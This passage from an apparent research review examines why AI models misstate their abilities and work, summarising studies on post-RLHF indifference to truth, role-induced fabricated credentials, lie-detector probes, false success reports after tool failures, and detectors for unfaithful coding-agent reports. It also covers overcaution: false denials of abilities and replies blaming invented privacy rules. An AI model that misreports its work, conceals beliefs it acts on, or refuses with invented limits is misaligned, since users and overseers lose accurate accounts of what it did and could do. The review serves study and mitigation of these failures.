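r = [(μ₁ − μ₀) / σ] × √(q(1 − q))

Here μ₁ is the model's average belief in the features it claimed, μ₀ is its average belief in those it denied, σ is the standard deviation of all its beliefs, and q is the share of features it claimed. The correlation r is 1 if claims follow beliefs perfectly and −1 if the model always claims the opposite of what it believes. Both values give an index of 0, because a model that lies systematically is not indifferent to the truth. An index near 1 means the claims are almost uncorrelated with the beliefs.

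Suppose a model gives a 90% probability to five features and 10% to another five. If it claims only the five likely ones, its index is 0. If it also claims four of the unlikely ones, r falls to 0.33 and the index rises to 0.67.

After RLHF, the index rose by 0.285 (95% interval: 0.216 to 0.355). The researchers conclude that the model still represented the facts about as well as before but was less committed to reporting them.

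A model that says yes very easily gets a high score on the index even if its beliefs still have some influence on its answers, as in the invented example. The index also works poorly when the beliefs hardly vary. GPT-4o scored 0.987 in a set of scenarios where the true answer was always unfavourable to the product, but an honest model could also score near 1 there, because its beliefs and answers would have almost no variation to correlate.

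The result for absent features doesn't depend on the index. Llama 3's input included the fact that the product lacked the feature, but after training, the model claimed the feature anyway in 67.9% of scenarios. Misreading cannot explain most of these claims, because the model made them in only 11.8% of scenarios before training.

This is good evidence that training can make a model's claims less sensitive to the truth, but weak evidence about current assistants, because both models are small and old and the training aimed only at immediate satisfaction. The models were also describing products on sale, not themselves.

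### Invented careers

A model that otherwise describes itself correctly can make false claims when the prompt assigns it a role. In *When Models Fabricate Credentials*, Diep (2025) asked 16 open-weight models how they had acquired their expertise, then asked three more questions about their reasoning and its limits. Models with no assigned role, or with the role of AI assistant, disclosed that they were AI in at least 99.8% of replies. When assigned the role of neurosurgeon, they disclosed this in only about 24% of replies. Some described going to medical school and training as surgeons.

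Diep then tried adding a phrase to the neurosurgeon prompt.

| Addition to the prompt | Replies that disclosed being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 23.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" | 13.7% |
| "Always prioritize honesty" | 28.3% |
| "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 65.8% |

The general honesty instruction raised disclosure by 4.7 percentage points, while explicit permission to disclose raised it by about 42. Diep concludes that the models can disclose and would do so by default, but the role suppresses this default.

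One objection is that the permission is really an instruction, which the models simply followed. Diep replies that an instruction to disclose should have brought the disclosure rate back to nearly 100%, and that the general honesty instruction should have worked better. Neither point is decisive. A model could be balancing two conflicting instructions, and it could apply the honesty instruction within the role, describing medical school as an honest neurosurgeon would. The words "true nature" also suggest that the role is not the whole truth. The results show that most of the models could disclose what they were, but not whether they represented the invented career as false while describing it.

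The effect of permission ranged from an 8-point fall for one model to an 89.5-point rise for another, and Diep tested it only with the neurosurgeon role. The figures also overstate how often models invented a career, because a reply that discusses the limits of surgical knowledge without mentioning AI counts as non-disclosure even if it contains no false biography.

### Can a yes or no reveal a belief?

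The index in *Machine Bullshit* assumes that a model's answer to a multiple-choice question shows what it believed while talking to the customer. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that this kind of inference is often unsafe because a model's beliefs depend heavily on its prompt. When they told Google's Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, they found it very difficult to make Gemini stop claiming to be Qwen. They think the prompt had probably changed its belief about its identity. If so, an assistant wrongly told in its instructions that it has a memory might sincerely believe that it does.

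They also argue that some apparent lies are fiction. One MASK scenario casts the model as a secret service agent whom the president questions about a security breach. Gemini's false answer included stage directions for its posture and voice, which suggests it was writing a scene rather than trying to fool anyone.

Asking the model directly often works when it has no reason to lie, as long as its answers stay consistent across different wordings. But a model that is keeping up a lie may repeat it when questioned. Smith and colleagues raise a similar doubt about underclaims. Models sometimes deny abilities they show in other conversations, possibly because they were trained to refuse requests, and it is unclear whether they are aware of having these abilities.

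Ren and colleagues have a partial reply, because MASK infers a model's belief from several answers. They ask the model about each fact three times without any pressure to lie, and add two indirect questions when the answer is a yes or no. If the answers conflict, they treat the model as having no belief on the matter, so it cannot count as lying. Otherwise, they compare the belief with what the model said under pressure. By this measure, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 27% of cases and Grok 2 in 63%. Among 27 older models, those trained with more computing power had more accurate beliefs but were, if anything, less honest, so the test measures something other than knowledge.

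Asking a question repeatedly accounts for unstable answers, but not for the possibility that the pressure itself changes the model's belief or invites role-play. Ren and colleagues tried to avoid prompts that present new evidence or obvious fiction, but newer Gemini models still judged most of the MASK scenarios they saw to be implausible as real instructions.

Researchers have also tried to read beliefs from a model's internal activity, using simple classifiers called probes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues, 2026) tested existing probes on Llama 3.3 70B with questions where the correct answer broke a formatting instruction and the wrong answer followed it. All but one did worse than chance, which suggests that they were detecting whether an answer followed instructions more than whether it was true. A new probe, trained on examples that separate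 the two, did much better, but it may have other weaknesses that nobody has tested for.

Even a model trained to lie may not believe the opposite of what it says, because it may only have learned a reflex. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore trained 13 models that state a hidden belief in their written reasoning and act on it. One model, trained to believe that its user was a woman, used feminine endings when it translated the user's sentences into French, but denied knowing the user's gender when asked. On these models, the detectors that used internal activity or answer probabilities had accuracies between 0.50 (chance) and 0.65. A judge that read the reasoning reached 0.82, partly because the researchers had chosen models whose beliefs were visible there. The researchers conclude that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

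The French translation is convincing because the model acted on a belief it denied having. Smith and colleagues also regard actions that contradict a claim as the best evidence of deception. An equivalent case for memory would be an assistant that promises to remember a user's settings, then writes itself a note that its next session will have no memory of this one.

Evidence in the model's input can also help show whether a false claim is dishonest. If a tool returns an error when the assistant tries to save a note, and the assistant then tells the user that it saved the note, a researcher has good reason to call this a knowing falsehood without questioning the model. The model may still have overlooked the error, so the evidence needs to be clear and hard to miss.

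### Four explanations

The most innocent explanation for a false claim is that the model lacked information. Lee attributes assistants' false claims to have called for help to prompts that assign a protective role without stating its limits, and compares the claims to confabulation. *Machine Bullshit* partly supports this explanation, because the models it tested falsely claimed features more often when the features were unmentioned than when they were listed as absent. But the models still claimed some features listed as absent, which is strong evidence that missing information isn't the full explanation. Smyth and colleagues reported another case that counts against it, in which an agent said it had read a service's full source after opening 41 of 100 files. The record of what it had opened was in its own session, so the information was available to it.

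A model with no information about its product may fall back on a generic idea of what AI assistants do. *Strangers to Themselves* found that models predict their own behaviour no better than they describe AI agents in general, which fits this explanation. But the explanation cannot account for Diep's results, because a generic idea of an AI assistant does not include medical school. It also cannot explain why Lee's models, which had no tools in any scenario, made far more false claims in some scenarios than in others.

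The explanation that training rewards complete-looking answers has the best causal evidence, because *Machine Bullshit* compared the same models before and after training. But that training rewarded pleasing the user, which is not quite the same as looking complete. Yang and Wang mention a related explanation, that tests scoring only accuracy teach models to answer when they should abstain, but they did not design their experiment to test it. If models have this habit, it must be easy to override, because a new reply format in their experiment raised Opus 5's rejections from 12 to 30 without retraining.

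Obedience to an assigned role explains Diep's results well, especially the further fall in disclosure when the prompt mentioned roleplaying. But disclosure also depended on the role. In reply to the opening question, models playing a financial adviser disclosed being an AI nearly ten times as often as those playing a neurosurgeon, perhaps because financial texts contain so many disclaimers. An assigned role also cannot explain why the reply format affected rejections, because Yang and Wang told the models to act as a mechanical engineer in both formats.

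These explanations can all be true of different claims. When an assistant claims to have a memory and nothing in its input suggests otherwise, the claim is probably an honest mistake, explained by missing information and a generic self-description. These two explanations are much less convincing when the input contradicts the claim, as with a feature listed as absent or files the agent never opened. In those cases, indifference to the truth seems more likely than lying. The RLHF that increased Llama's false claims also increased its true ones, as one would expect if the model had learned to say yes rather than to contradict its beliefs.

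## What makes such claims rarer?

If a model makes false claims because its source is unclear, a clearer source should make them rarer. Researchers have tested this by rewording the text that tools return to agents. They have also tried reporting rules and checks on finished answers. Most of these experiments measure claims about actions and results, and none involved rewriting a design document. Applying their findings to a claim such as "I remember our past sessions" therefore takes some inference.

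### Clearer descriptions of what a tool did

Jeffries (2026), in *Who Verifies the Tools?*, studied an AI research assistant for a historical archive. The assistant has no direct view of the archive's database and receives only the text that code called a formatter produces from each search. The archive has 4,772 documents with dates in 1920, but one search tool fetched at most 20, and its formatter returned "Found 20 document(s)", which gave the assistant no indication that there were 4,752 more.

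For each of 32 searches, Jeffries prepared a misleading description of the result and a clearer one. Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.1 Pro answered the same question from each description five times, so each percentage in the table is based on 120 answers.

| Fault in the misleading text | Change in the clearer text | Overclaims, misleading text | Overclaims, clearer text |
|---|---|---|---|
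| Scope: reported a search of the full text | Stated that the search covered only the first million characters | 100% | 8% |
| Completeness: gave the number of documents fetched as the number found | Gave the true total | 62% | 0% |
| Uncertainty: gave an estimated page number as exact | Marked it as an estimate | 100% | 20% |
| Provenance: gave a number without its type | Labelled it as a document number | 100% | 94% |

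In the provenance cases, the user asked for the number of a page scan, but the tool's output contained only a document number. Only 7 of the 120 answers based on the clearer text said there was no scan number. Mistaking a document number for a scan number is hard to notice in use, because nearly every document number is also a valid scan number for some unrelated item. Jeffries concludes that software should enforce the difference between the two kinds of number.

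But provenance may not be uniquely difficult. The clearer text often included instructions as well as facts, and the experiment cannot separate their effects. One scope example included an instruction not to tell the user that a search term was absent. In the provenance example, the only change was from "[1064]" to "[doc:1064]", which may have been too small a hint.

The misleading text also included instructions, which in the same scope example allowed the agent to report the term as absent from the transcript. An agent that did so was repeating its source faithfully, much like a model that repeats an over-promise in a manual.

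A separate checking agent has the same problem if it reads the same text. Jeffries gave three models 30 false answers about scope, completeness and uncertainty. The models accepted all the answers when given the misleading text and rejected them all when given the clearer text.

### When a tool fails silently

In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to use a tool to look up facts such as an account balance, and the tool always failed. The study counts a reply as dishonest, regardless of what the model believed, if it gives a value that the tool's result cannot support or declines for an invented reason.

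None of the replies were dishonest when the tool returned the status "error", but about 19% were when it returned "ok" with an unusable value. The rate was highest, at 45.3%, when the tool returned a placeholder such as "[REDACTED]".

The status is probably not the only cause of this difference, because a placeholder also puts something where the answer should be. Results that were empty but marked "ok" are a fairer comparison, and they led to dishonest replies 8.1% of the time. The study also counts a reply as a fabrication if it only repeats the placeholder, although "The balance is [REDACTED]" would mislead few users.

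A clear status helps only if the model acts on it. In *Search Engines Never Say No*, Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026) removed from a search index the articles needed to answer certain trivia questions. The search tool then returned either irrelevant passages or a message that it had found nothing reliable. Two Qwen3 models and Claude Haiku 4.5 declined to answer 84% of the questions when they received the message, compared with 24% when they received irrelevant passages.

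Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 barely changed, declining 3% of questions instead of 1%. They usually answered from memory, which can help with trivia but is a poor guide to what a particular product can do. In 39% of cases they were right without having seen a supporting passage. An instruction in the system prompt had more effect, and with it they declined 17% of questions.

The researchers also tried putting a low-confidence warning above the irrelevant passages. Qwen3 8B and Haiku 4.5 then declined 24% of questions, up from 21% without the warning. When the warning replaced the passages, they declined 76%. A warning may therefore have little effect if the misleading text stays beside it.

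### Rules for reporting

An agent may report success even when a failure is obvious. In *Failure-Transparent Agents*, Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2026) wrote 100 tasks in which the model could see that a tool had failed, for example because a test runner had crashed. Six models answered each task twice under each of three sets of instructions. One set only asked for an accurate and helpful answer. Another also prohibited unsupported claims and asked the model to disclose what it could not do.

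The remaining set was an "evidence contract", which required the model to fill in four fields. If an assistant tried to save a user's settings and the memory tool returned an error, its reply under such a contract might look like this invented example:

- Status: Blocked. Your settings are not saved.
- Evidence: The memory tool returned the error "storage full".
- Limitation: I won't have these settings in our next session.
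- Next action: Delete an old note so that I can try again, or keep your own copy.

| Outcome | Basic instructions | Plain transparency instruction | Evidence contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim of success | 22.8% | 9.3% | 0.8% |
| Invented detail | 28.3% | 14.3% | 0.8% |
| Useful answer | 74.9% | 89.2% | 98.8% |

The share of useful answers rose with the contract. But the tool had failed in every task, so the experiment could not show whether the contract also makes models report failure when a tool has worked. The contract would be most likely to reduce useful answers in tasks where the tool works.

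The plain instruction worked much better for some models than for others. It cut Claude Sonnet 5's rate of false success from 34% to 3%, but lowered Nemotron Super 3's only from 26.5% to 20.5%. With the contract, no model's rate exceeded 2%.

These rates are weak evidence of how often models overclaim on ordinary requests. Under the basic instructions, the first three models tested falsely claimed success in 85% of tasks where the user forced a choice, and almost never in neutral tasks. Forced choices account for about 60% of those models' false claims of success. The contract may have helped mainly by giving the models an acceptable way to decline the choice.

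*Fabrication After Tool Failure* supports this explanation. Telling the model to write "retrieval_status: OK" or "retrieval_status: FAILED" before each answer reduced dishonest replies from 14.1% to 0.9%. Telling it to check the tool's result, without a status line, reduced them only to 6.5%. However, the status line may account for only part of the first reduction, because the instruction also listed most of the kinds of failure in the test, including redacted placeholders and unreadable text. Similarly, the models in Yang and Wang's study rejected more impossible problems when they could label them "flawed".

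A reply can give the correct status and still be wrong elsewhere. In one experiment in *When Passing Checks Do Not Establish Completion* (Gao, 2026), all 122 status labels that coding agents delivered were correct, but 16 responses misreported facts and 11 others went beyond the permitted scope.

A plain request for honesty may also fail when the truth conflicts with another goal. In *Trilemma* (2026), agents acting as employees could get the task they wanted only by misleading colleagues, revealing a secret or refusing to explain. Of 100 agents given a paragraph asking for honesty, 28 made false claims, compared with 30 without it. Only 12 acknowledged in their reasoning that the claim was false, down from 21 without the paragraph, so the instruction may have made the deception harder to detect without making it rarer.

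### Supplying the missing evidence

A model can also correct a claim after making it. Bronder (2026), in *Why Didn't It Check?*, gave Qwen3-32B small tables with one value missing, told it that a missing value was unknown, and let it look the value up with one tool call. In 33 of 512 replies, the model gave a definite answer that depended on the missing value without looking it up.

Bronder returned to the point where the model had made each of those claims and continued the conversation in three ways. The model withdrew all 33 claims when the tool supplied evidence against the answer, and kept all 33 when the evidence supported it. It changed none of them when the tool's reply had the same format but no information, so another turn was not enough without new evidence.

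The repair result comes from one model, Qwen. Bronder also tested Gemma 4, but it looked up the value all 512 times, so it made no claims to repair. The Qwen experiment tested only whether the model would withdraw a positive claim. A model that wrongly denies a function might respond differently to evidence that the function works.

In a separate test, a program decided when Qwen needed more evidence. It tried every possibility for the missing value and intervened if any of them would make the model's definite answer wrong. It intervened in 21 of 64 cases, in which 10 answers were wrong and 11 were right by luck. After the model saw the evidence, all 64 answers were correct.

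A program could apply this rule to the question "Can you remember me?", because the answer depends on whether anyone has built phase 2. Most questions about a long design document would be harder, because the program would first have to work out which missing facts matter.

### Detecting false work reports

In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, Yang, He and colleagues (2026) classified 339 false or unsupported claims that agents made in real conversations with developers. In each case the user objected and the agent then admitted the problem, so the sample favours errors that people notice.

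| Category | Share of claims | Subtypes |
|---|---|---|
| Overstated task success | 69.3% | Incomplete work; failure under a promised condition; an intermediate result treated as proof that something works |
| Misreported observations | 13.3% | Wrong quantity; wrong account of an action; wrong check result |
| Faulty technical explanations | 12.4% | Unsupported cause; incorrect technical rule |
| Misattributed evidence | 8.3% | Wrong source; wrong object; wrong version |

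The shares add up to more than 100% because some claims belong to several categories. Many of the claims accompanied real work. One agent tested a plugin with a simulated client, which took 19 milliseconds, and assured the user that it would start normally. When the user tried it with the real program, it hung.

In a separate random sample, 162 of 435 reports (37%) contained at least one false or unsupported claim. Yang and colleagues used these reports to test FaithDetector, which runs on GPT-6 Astra and uses the categories to check each claim against the record of the agent's work. They also gave the same model the same records and simply asked it to find unfaithful claims.

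| | FaithDetector | Simple request |
|---|---|---|
| False or unsupported claims caught | 87% | 60% |
| Alarms that were correct | 91% | 79% |
| Sensitivity (d′), calculated from the published rates | 3.1 | 2.0 |

FaithDetector's macro-F1, which averages performance on faithful and unfaithful claims, was 93.1%, against 80.4% for the simple request. Its higher d′ shows that it was better at telling the two kinds of claim apart, not just more likely to label claims unfaithful.

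As with CASCADE, a smaller share of FaithDetector's alarms would be correct where errors are rare. If 2% of the claims were false or unsupported, instead of about a fifth, and the detector made mistakes at the same rates, about 44% of its alarms would be correct. The researchers also acknowledge that their annotations may share errors with the detector.

FaithDetector can catch some false claims about functions. One agent reported that a list had "infinite scroll", but the code loaded more entries only when the user pressed a button. A claim such as "I remember our past sessions" may be harder to check this way, because the record of an agent's work may not show what the product around it can do.

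### Rewriting the "phase 2" entry

These experiments suggest a better entry for the invented assistant whose design document says "Long-term memory: phase 2." None of them tested the entry below, and its version numbers and date are invented.

| Field | Before phase 2 | After release |
|---|---|---|
| Function | Remember information between sessions | Remember information between sessions |
| Status | Not available; planned for phase 2 | Available |
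| Version | 1.4 | 2.0 |
| Evidence that it ran | None; version 1.4 has no memory store | On 3 March, a test saved a note in one session and retrieved it in the next |
| Instruction | Tell users that this version cannot remember past sessions | Check for a saved note before claiming to remember something |

The status begins with "Not available" so that the model doesn't have to infer this from "phase 2". Ghimire and Damian similarly advise developers who write rules in context files to state the goal, the current exceptions and the direction of change.

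Moving any detailed description of the planned memory to another file would probably also help. Otherwise, "Not available" might have as little effect as the warning that Chandradevan and colleagues placed above irrelevant passages.

The version field matters because evidence can be real but out of date. One agent in Yang and colleagues' study reported that a new fix was "deployed and healthy", but the successful health check was for an older version.

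The evidence should come from a test of the whole function because, as with Lita, a growing store of notes does not show that the memory works. The instruction is there because Jeffries's clearer text combined facts with instructions, and the facts alone might have less effect.

The entry will still become misleading if nobody updates it. Ghimire and Damian found that when a file or folder mentioned in a context file disappeared, developers usually either corrected the mention in the same commit (a saved set of code changes) or left it wrong. The uncorrected mentions had been out of date for a median of 59 days. *Codified Context* (2026) describes a script that warns a coding agent when code has changed but its specification has not. An automatic test at each release could go further and fill in the status, version and evidence fields.

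### The risk of denying too much

If the entry still read "Not available" after phase 2 went live, it would probably cause more false denials than the vaguer original wording. Lee's untested advice to tell assistants what they cannot do carries the same risk.

General warnings can also produce false explanations. In *Guardrails as Scapegoats*, Singh (2026) gave four older models tools that silently returned unusable data. With a neutral prompt, only one of 396 replies blamed an invented policy or limit. When the prompt also told the models to protect privacy and confidential information, 15 of 380 replies did (3.9%). One reply blamed "privacy and security protocols" for a missing allergy history, although the tool had failed.

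Training can have a similar effect. *Small agents should know what their tools do* (2026) found about 780 examples in a public training set with phrases such as "I don't have access to tools that...". A model with 4 billion parameters generalised from such examples and refused too readily. Training models to assess themselves should therefore include tasks they can do as well as tasks they cannot.

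Automatic checks can be wrong too. Chandradevan and colleagues used a language model to decide when the search tool should report that it had found nothing. With Qwen3 8B, the tool reported finding nothing for 28% of answerable questions in one set and 36% in another. If a similar check filled in the status field, it could mark working functions as unavailable.

Truthful refusals can also look like false denials. In *Fabrication After Tool Failure*, 336 of the original 1,024 questions were about information that the tool was never meant to provide. A judge without a description of the tool tended to treat truthful refusals to answer them as false, so the researchers left these questions out of their main results.

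*AgentAbstain* (2026) uses paired tasks to measure both failing to decline and declining too often. Yang and colleagues propose comparing accurate, exaggerated and overcautious reports of the same work, because rewarding agents only for avoiding false claims would encourage them to leave out real achievements.

Researchers could test the rewritten entry by giving one group of assistants the original document and another a version with the new fields throughout, then asking both groups about planned and working functions. A higher d′ would show that the new version helped, while a higher c alone would show only that the assistants had become more cautious.
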